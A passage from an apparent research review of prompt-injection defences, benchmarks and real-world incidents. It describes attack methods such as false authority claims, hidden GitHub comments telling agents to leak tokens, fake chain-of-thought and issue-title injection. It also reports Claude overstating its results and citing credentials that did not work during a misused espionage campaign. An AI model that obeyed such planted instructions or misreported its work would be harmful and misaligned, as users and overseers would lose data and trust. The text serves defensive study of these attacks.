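| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
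| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for everyday use. Every item in it is harmless, so every flagged item is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that tested this classifier only on familiar emails could expect fewer than one false alarm per hundred harmless emails, then get more than one in six after connecting a new mailbox.

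Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the gap, but Fomin does not claim to have proved this. Removing the 14 features that depended most on particular datasets barely changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for helping a classifier generalise also failed to close the gap.

Leaving out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one remains in the training data. When Fomin left out both datasets of openly harmful requests, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when one was left out at a time.

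Results for tool injections were especially erratic. With InjecAgent left out of training, the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while one based on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none. Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because none of the five harmless datasets consists of tool conversations and InjecAgent contains only attacks. A classifier that flagged every conversation with a tool in it would have scored 100%. Matched controls with harmless tool results would show whether the classifier recognises the attack or only the format.

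### Jailbreak guardrails and 203 injections

Guardrails can also face attacks they were not built for. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, mainly compared how guardrails handle jailbreaks, but they also tested those based on language models on 203 prompt injections from a public Deepset dataset. None of the injections diverted a guardrail from its task, but the guardrails' ability to detect them was "modest at best".

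Fomin's copy of the same dataset has 546 prompts, of which 37.2%, or 203, are attacks. Wang and colleagues also used 203 items, so they probably took every attack in the main part of the dataset and left out the other 343 prompts, which are harmless. Those prompts would have been useful controls, since they come from the same source as the attacks.

Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on other datasets instead. On prompts that look harmful but aren't, one version of the SelfDefend guardrail blocked 22.1%. WildGuard blocked more than 10% when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the model's response. These rates are informative about ordinary use, but they don't show whether a guardrail can distinguish the 203 injections from similar harmless text.

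The test also provides little evidence about tool injections, because the dataset consists of short prompts that try to override instructions or draw out biased political statements, with no tool involved. Its label, "prompt injection", covers both direct prompts like these and tool injections, so a researcher who selected by label alone could easily mistake one for the other.

### Checking each tool call before it runs

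Instead of screening text for suspicious content, a guardrail can check what the agent is about to do. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a small model called TS-Guard for this purpose. Before each tool call, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, and makes three judgments:

- whether the user's request is harmful;
- whether the call is connected to an attack in a tool's output;
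- whether the call is safe, unsafe or somewhere in between.

During training, TS-Guard lost a third of its reward for each wrong judgment. This taught it to connect an unsafe call with its cause, and it did better than a version trained only on the safety label.

Mou and colleagues trained on one collection of agent tasks and three of the ten subject areas in Agent Security Bench. They used nothing from AgentDojo or AgentHarm for training. The results below show how the guardrails performed on 1,220 proposed calls from AgentDojo, 352 of which were unsafe.

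| Guardrail | Unsafe calls detected | Safe calls flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97.2% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates. For example, TS-Guard judged 1,119 calls correctly (91.72%). Of these, 315 were unsafe, so the other 804 were safe. There were 868 safe calls in all, so TS-Guard raised 64 false alarms.

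Mou and colleagues observed that several guardrails, including GPT-4o and ShieldAgent, flag most of what the agent does after an attack appears in the conversation, including the work the user asked for. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent still look excellent when judged on detection alone.

By the same calculation, TS-Guard's false alarm rate was 4% on the seven unused subject areas of Agent Security Bench and 46% on AgentHarm, where it flagged 95 of 206 safe calls. The rate was lower on the benchmark that also supplied training items, as would be expected from Fomin's results. But AgentHarm differs in other ways too. For example, its harmful instructions come from the user, so some of the flagged calls may be harmless early steps in a malicious task, and blocking those would do little damage.

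The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system responds to it. Many guardrails stop the agent when they detect an attack. Mou and colleagues instead returned TS-Guard's assessment to the agent and let it choose another step. They tested both designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Protection | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
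| Stop the agent when the guardrail detects an attack | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return TS-Guard's assessment to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The two designs stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the agent completed about twice as many tasks when it could continue. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the difference was smaller (42.7% against 36.5%). The explanation in the feedback also seems to matter. On injections from Agent Security Bench, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 7% of the time with TS-Guard's full assessment and 26% of the time with only its safety rating.

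### Tool integrations left out of training

A company that connects its agent to a new service needs a guardrail that works on text from that service. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested this in *AgentRedBench* with attacks on 24 business services, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, which they call integrations.

The attacks exploit details the user left unspecified. For instance, a user asks the agent to reply to any urgent email without saying where to send the reply, and a planted email supplies the attacker's address. The agent is allowed to send a reply, so there is no obvious command to override. A language model writes a new attack for each run and revises it after a failure, with up to five attempts.

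Without a guardrail, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney selected the 215 scenarios from a pool of 1,731, keeping only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They therefore treat the rates as upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank, but the ranking is subject to the same bias. Haiku's rate was 79.5%, and they attribute its 47-point gap with Sonnet to safety training, but part of the gap may come from selecting scenarios that Haiku had failed. However, the similar rate for Gemini 3 Flash suggests that the scenarios are hard for other models too.

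Dingeto and Leeney then trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does. The training data contained 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless tool results. It left out the Slack, Linear, Salesforce and calendar integrations.

AgentRedGuard detected 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) on those four integrations, which were new to the classifier. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results from realistic runs and one on 404 artificial harmless results. Dingeto and Leeney drew the harmless results at random from all the integrations, so the test does not show how often AgentRedGuard would raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar service. Fomin's Enron result is a reason to measure that rate. Zero false alarms in 110 results is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, or up to about 30 interruptions per 1,000 harmless tool results.

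The other guardrails detected few of the attacks. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 9.8% of the attacks and 13.6% of the harmless results, so a flag from it did not indicate an attack. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard detected at most 1.5%. Prompt Guard 2 detected none, although it detected 37.3% of the indirect injections in Fomin's tests. Neither figure should be taken as its general detection rate. Fomin used a larger version, but the test items probably explain much of the difference, because Dingeto and Leeney deliberately avoided the overt commands that such classifiers learn to recognise.

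AgentRedGuard's detection rate fell more when something other than the integration changed.

| What the training data left out | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- |
| Four integrations | 99.2% |
| One of the three main types of attack | 81.7–88.6% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4 mini | 85.5% |

This pattern makes sense if the classifier recognises features typical of the model that wrote the attacks. Two Claude models wrote all the training attacks, and Dingeto and Leeney point out that these share features such as fake audit notices and official-sounding addresses. An attack on Slack can therefore closely resemble one on Gmail if the same model wrote both. AgentRedGuard missed between 10% and 15% of attacks written by a new model, up from under 1%. All of these attacks come from one benchmark, so a test on attacks from another team would be harder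 still.

With AgentRedGuard in place, the attack success rate against three models fell from 86–88% to 10–11% in scenarios where an attack had worked at least once without the guardrail. These runs reused the earlier attack texts. An attacker who could test new texts against AgentRedGuard would probably succeed more often.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Classifiers work alongside the main model. Developers can also train the main model to follow the instruction hierarchy, and Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge for that purpose. They wanted tasks that a short program could grade, because a language model grader can make mistakes that the model in training may learn to exploit.

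One task works like this:

1. A language model writes a simple rule for the system message, for instance that every response must contain the word "kiwi". It leaves the user's message blank.
2. It also writes a grading program, which here looks for "kiwi" in the response. The researchers try each program on sample responses that should pass or fail, and discard the task if the program gets them wrong.
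3. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a user message meant to make the main model break the rule. It tries the message on the current version of the model, learns whether the response passed, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries.
4. The attacker's final message fills the blank. The main model answers several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass.

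The attacker itself does not change, but its messages get harder to resist because it must find ones that work on an improving model.

The attacker controls only the lower-ranking message, so nothing it writes can change the right answer. Even if a user message claims that an administrator has dropped the rule, the response must still contain "kiwi". This makes the grading reliable, but it also means that an authority claim in the blank is never valid. These tasks therefore give the model little practice at the problem in SudoBench, where some claimed permissions are real.

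A model could also earn high rewards by refusing whenever it sees a word such as "password". The items with a non-confidential password discourage this, as do similar requests that the higher-ranking message allows. Guo and colleagues tested their effect by training another model without them.

| Training tasks | Attacks resisted | Score on allowed requests | Helpfulness in sensitive conversations |
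| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the allowed requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Leaving out the allowed requests made the model slightly more resistant to attacks and considerably less useful.

### What the training improved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and call the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks, meaning the share of cases in which it followed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

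The gains varied widely across the benchmarks. Robustness on one version of Tensor Trust, the test set from the online password game, rose from 76% to 91%, but it stayed at 86% on a set of conflicts between system and developer messages. On a password test called Gandalf, GPT-5-Mini already scored 99%, so there was almost no room to improve. With a different choice of 16 benchmarks, the same training could have produced a much larger or smaller average gain.

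The most relevant test for false authority is Impersonation, which uses counterfeit system messages. Guo and colleagues kept this attack method out of training, although training included the same kinds of underlying tasks. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted it significantly better than the original model did, and also improved on two other sets of held-out attacks, one from an automated attacker and one from people. If these three sets are among the 16 benchmarks, as the published counts suggest, the remaining results imply that average robustness on the three rose from roughly 72% to 93%.

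In the stricter test, 127 paid attackers tried to break the original and trained models. Those who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the model withstood every attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a second model checking its responses | 43 | 92.9% |

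The attackers made more attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R and still succeeded less often, so the improvement is probably somewhat larger than the last column suggests. The test shows that the model could handle new attacks by determined people, but it doesn't show whether the model could handle new kinds of task, because all the tasks belonged to the same 19 types as the training data.

Resistance to tool injections also improved, and the size of the gain again depended on the test. GPT-5-Mini-R's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, and from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes instructions planted in tool output.

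Over-refusal did not get noticeably worse. GPT-5-Mini-R's score on allowed requests rose from 79% to 100% on items similar to those in training and fell from 91% to 90% on the corresponding items from Tensor Trust. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions stayed about the same. Chat quality declined slightly, with the share of comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 71% to 66%. A measure of whether users would like the style of the responses fell from 46% to 40%.

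Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R after the model's own training had ended. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout its training. Having a second model check the responses slowed the rise, even though the same safeguard had added little on fixed tests. A developer who relied on those tests might have removed it as unnecessary.

### What GPT-Red found after fixed tests stopped working

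A fixed test becomes less useful once a model passes nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest model scored above 97% on several of its tests for injections in web pages and developer tools. Such a score could mean that the model has few weaknesses left, or that the test doesn't cover the ones it still has.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to find the missing attacks. It trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. A defender earned one when it resisted the attack and also finished the user's task, so it couldn't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which should make it less likely to repeat a few tricks, a problem He and colleagues found in other automated attackers.

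To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and human attackers did so in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts by GPT-Red or by the human attackers. A program can make far more attempts than a person, so part of GPT-Red's advantage may come from making more attempts. That would still matter for security, since real attackers can use programs too.

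An early version also found an attack OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Human attackers in the Arena averaged a 4.3% success rate with a similar strategy, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the Arena attacks were indirect and targeted different models.

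GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside its training scenarios. OpenAI had it attack an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, first in simulation and then on the real machine. GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fake chain-of-thought attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that also resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections. Although the test scenarios were new, GPT-Red produced attacks for both the training and this test. AgentRedGuard's results show how much stronger a defence can look when it is tested against the attacker it was trained on. Attacks from an independent source would be better evidence. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities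 and did not start refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either.

### Putting untrusted text under the tool label

If training teaches a model to give tool results the least authority, developers might be able to protect an application just by presenting all untrusted text as a tool result. A small experiment tested this on language models that grade other texts. For example, a student's answer could contain a sentence meant to trick the grader into marking it correct. The experimenters put the text to be graded either in the user's message or in the result of a made-up tool call, and gave an attacker model seven rounds to find wording that would fool the grader.

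In an experiment with seven models and three grading tasks, the tool label did not broadly help models resist the attacks. It usually made the attacks more successful when the task was to mark mathematics answers as correct or incorrect. Results were mixed on the other two tasks, rating answers from 1 to 10 and choosing the better of two, and no model reliably benefited.

Many of the successful attacks were authority claims, either that the answer had already passed a check or that the grader had to give a certain verdict. The experimenters suggest that models learn to trust tool results as a source of facts because search results and program outputs are usually right. Giving low priority to instructions in tool results then offers little protection against false statements, such as the "verified source" notes in Kumar and Chopra's tests.

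A warning alone sometimes worked better than the tool label. With GPT-5.4 grading mathematics, attacks at the 75th percentile of strength succeeded 97% of the time against the tool label alone. A warning in the system message, with the answer left in the user's message, cut this to zero. Combining a warning with the tool label left it at 86%. The effect of warnings varied by model and task, so they are not a general solution.

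The experiment was too small to rule out benefits elsewhere. Attack strength varied widely between searches, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the experimenters replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on, fewer succeeded, and the tool label no longer appeared to raise the success rate. However, 27% of the attacks under that label still worked.

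## Attacks reported against deployed systems

In benchmarks and contests, the organisers choose the attacker's goal. Evidence of what people attempt against deployed products comes mainly from incident reports, which usually describe successful attacks, and from surveys of web pages and other text, which count attempts.

### Posing as a security firm

The clearest published case of a false authority claim is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing.

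The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, such as finding weaknesses, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

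Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation, but the group's software also split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Nobody ran the same operation without the claim, so it is unclear how much of the failure the claim caused. The claim was also hard to judge, because security firms do break into their clients' networks with permission, and a model may see much the same request whether or not permission was given.

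The model's trained refusal failed, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the group because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. Most of these measures rely on patterns of activity, so they don't depend on the model identifying the user.

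### From an issue title to a software release

A tool injection did measurable harm in February 2026. Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Issues are bug reports or requests, and anyone with an account can usually post one on a public project. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed on 9 February that an attacker could use this agent as the first step towards tampering with Cline's software. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline.

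The attacker had put an instruction in an issue's title, and the agent carried it out. Other weaknesses, in how the project stored temporary files and credentials, then let the attacker obtain the credential for publishing new versions. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person or automated system can download a package several times.

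Cline revoked the credential, removed the issue-sorting agent and switched to short-lived credentials for publishing, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. These changes limit what an attacker can do after an injection succeeds, but they don't make a model better at recognising one.

An independent investigation of the case, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept and used it before Khan meant to publish it. This fits Snyk's dates if the attacker stole the credential before 9 February and used it on 17 February. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies conducting overt testing on Cline.

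### July 2026: a demonstration and some live attempts

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research, released within about ten days in July, on attacks against AI agents. In one, Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension could therefore fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

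This was a demonstration by researchers, not a crime. The extension falsely presented its own action as the user's. It planted no text, so this was not a tool injection. Training a model to rank messages by role would not help, because the request would arrive as a genuine user request, so the extension itself has to check who clicked.

There were also live attempts that month. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found an issue posted to Google's Gemini CLI project on 29 July that looked like an ordinary bug report but contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display and an agent receives. The comment addressed the project's agent for finding duplicate issues, claimed that the agent was in maintenance mode, and told it to copy an access token to a place where later steps could expose it. On 18 July, someone had posted a hidden note to a Microsoft project,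 claiming that the issue had already passed review and that the project's classifier must let it through.

Both cases were tool injections that relied on false authority. Nakibly and Babo measured what people had posted but not its effects, so neither case is evidence of harm. Both texts were still online on 10 November. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 34 were intact that day, including some in issues that maintainers had closed, because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

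It is often impossible to tell whether a researcher or a criminal wrote such a text. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, but criminals can use the same services. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless texts that were labeled as tests. They kept texts that were labeled as tests but asked an agent to run commands, because an attacker can easily add a false label.

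### What surveys find

Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a survey of prompt injections on the public web, in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2–3 billion pages. Google searched for typical injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

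The remaining texts included pranks, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files. Google judged their sophistication low, and most seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

Google reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but does not say what share of pages contained an injection. A 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the figure refers to a count, a larger snapshot could account for part of the rise.

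In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a rate. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches. Nakibly and Babo covered GitHub, mostly between August 2025 and September 2026. Employers increasingly screen résumés with language models, and *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in résumés using documents from the recruitment company hireEZ.

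| Survey | Texts examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 9,676 pages with an injection | 8 per million |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 43 hidden attacks | 0.3 per million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 résumés | Hidden injections of any kind | About 1% |

The web figure includes text that site owners wrote to protect their content or detect bots, while the GitHub figure includes only attacks. GitHub had 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI agents, or 16 per million, when all such text is counted, whether or not it was an attack. Nakibly and Babo compare this with about 13 injections per million web pages, but that rate includes injections that Khodayari and colleagues found through targeted searches of two other databases. The rate for Common Crawl alone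 is 10 per million.

The résumé figure would shrink the most under a shared definition. Over 90% of the résumé injections contained no instruction, only hidden content such as a list of skills or invented experience. If tool injection is defined as a planted instruction, fewer than about 200 résumés would count, or less than 0.1%.

The hidden skills may still help an applicant. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for this setting, cites a finding that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. As in the trivia experiments with false "verified source" notes, a model can reject every instruction in a document and still treat its false statements as true.

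The GitHub survey also illustrates the selection problems that arise with benchmarks. When Nakibly and Babo tried a keyword search on one month of data and removed some obvious noise, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false positives. They therefore searched for hidden text and had language models classify it. After they removed text that came from projects' own templates, 1,019 items were still labeled "attack", but only 32 of them were attacks. Another 11 attacks had a different label. A test set built from the "attack" label alone would have been 97% false positives and missed a quarter of the known attacks.

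### Evidence of criminal tools

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists prompt injection against AI deployments among the methods of opportunistic criminals, alongside older ones such as searching public code for passwords. These reports are evidence of criminal interest, but the list doesn't show how often criminals use each method or how often it works.

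Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten texts found on live websites, with goals that included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys. The security company found them by searching for a few well-known phrases. Without the number of pages searched, the ten examples cannot give a rate. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both the Google and Forcepoint findings, describes the web as slowly filling up with such traps, which is an overstatement for now at 8 pages per million.

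GitHub doesn't show a clear rise in attacks. Nakibly and Babo collected every new public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 and found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in the four months. One account posted 11 of the 15 in June. Hidden text addressed to agents did grow quickly, but mainly because projects were using it to coordinate their own agents.

### How real attacks compare with benchmark items

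AgentDojo's standard attack is a useful point of comparison because so many studies use it.

| | AgentDojo's standard attack | Injections on the web | Attacks on GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | A message that claims to come from the user | Usually a blunt order to drop the current task | Over half address an agent that the project runs |
| Typical goal | A harmful action, such as a payment or data theft | Nonsense output, content protection or bot detection | Stealing secrets (44%) |
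| Attacker's knowledge | The user's name, the model and where the agent will look | Usually little about the agent | The agent's real tools or output fields in 21% of cases |

Benchmarks give attackers more information than a typical web attacker has. A site owner rarely knows which agent will visit, whom it is working for or what tools it has. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena knew even more than the attacker in AgentDojo. Attacks on GitHub come closer to benchmark conditions, because a project's public files often show how its agent works.

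The goals differ even more. Of the 15,387 web injections that Khodayari and colleagues validated across all their sources, 8,894 tried to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage, and only 13 tried to steal data. A benchmark made up entirely of thefts and unauthorised payments therefore represents web injections poorly. It represents GitHub attacks better, since 19 of the 43 attacks there tried to steal secrets and 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict.

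False authority seems to be less common on the web than in contests. Khodayari and colleagues label some injections as using "authority pressure". Because an injection can have several goals, their published counts give only a range for the total, from 1,684 to 3,527, or 11–23%. None of the 13 attempts at data theft used it. In the Arena, 41% of attempts posed as an authority or the user, but the two studies may have defined the category differently.

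Real injections are also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted theirs into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, an order to return random numbers, accounted for 3,504 injections, so a random sample of 100 would include about 23 versions of it. The GitHub attacks are repetitive on a smaller scale. The 11 from one account were copies of a single request to promote the account and its projects.

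Most of these texts did not work when researchers tried them on models. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 web injections on 13 models in four page formats, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text followed them 8% of the time. The models only had to summarise a page, so these rates are weak evidence about agents that can send email or spend money.

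Nakibly and Babo tested their 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four models obeyed none of them, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed 8 (19%). These included half of the attacks that tried to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. The attack on Gemini CLI failed on all five models, but none of them was a Gemini model. Each model was tested only once on each attack, so even a model that obeyed none could obey up to about 8% of the time.

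Removing hidden comments before the models read the text stopped every attack in this test. It would also remove a lot of legitimate text, since two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to agents came from projects writing to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that a project's agents can still read what its members write. A benchmark would need hidden instructions from both project members and outsiders to test such a filter fairly.

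If a benchmark matched the real-world mix of attacks, most items would be pranks and orders to produce nonsense. A guardrail could then score well while failing on every attempt to steal a credential. The Cline attack needed only one issue title. Reporting results separately for each attack goal would avoid having to choose between common attacks and harmful ones.

### What goes unreported

Readers can learn little from incident reports about how often attacks succeed. Suppose a product faces 10,000 injection attempts, of which 20 succeed. The victims notice 10 of the successes and publish 5, and the company publishes one failed attempt because it is interesting. Readers then see six attacks, five of them successful, and might conclude that injections work 83% of the time, when the true rate is 0.2%. They would also underestimate the harm, because they would know of only 5 of the 20 successes.

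Unlike incident reports, surveys include failed attempts, but they usually don't show which attempts worked on a real agent. Dividing the known incidents by the known attempts would not give a success rate, because incident reports and surveys cover different systems and periods.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It can see only what people do with its own models, and it noticed the espionage group because the operation was so sustained. A person who made the same false claim once, for a single intrusion, might have escaped notice. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* points out that Anthropic did not name any of the targets, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

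Security companies have a commercial reason to publish alarming examples. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, based its 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents* on the company's own data, and the report recommends the company's products. Its examples may still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to studies that state how much text they searched. Nakibly, Babo and some of the résumé researchers also work for companies with an interest in the subject. Nakibly and Babo have published every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check their judgments.

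Victims may prefer to downplay an incident. Cline called its breach an "unauthorized publication" of low severity, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* disputes that description.

Even the large surveys miss whole categories of attack. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, and it can miss an injection that a site shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages. The GitHub survey counted only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack in a visible issue title, like the one in the Cline case. None of the three surveys covered private email or workplace chat, where many agents now read text from outsiders.

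False authority claims typed by users are even harder to count, because most of the conversations are private and the company that runs the model would have to find out which claims were false.
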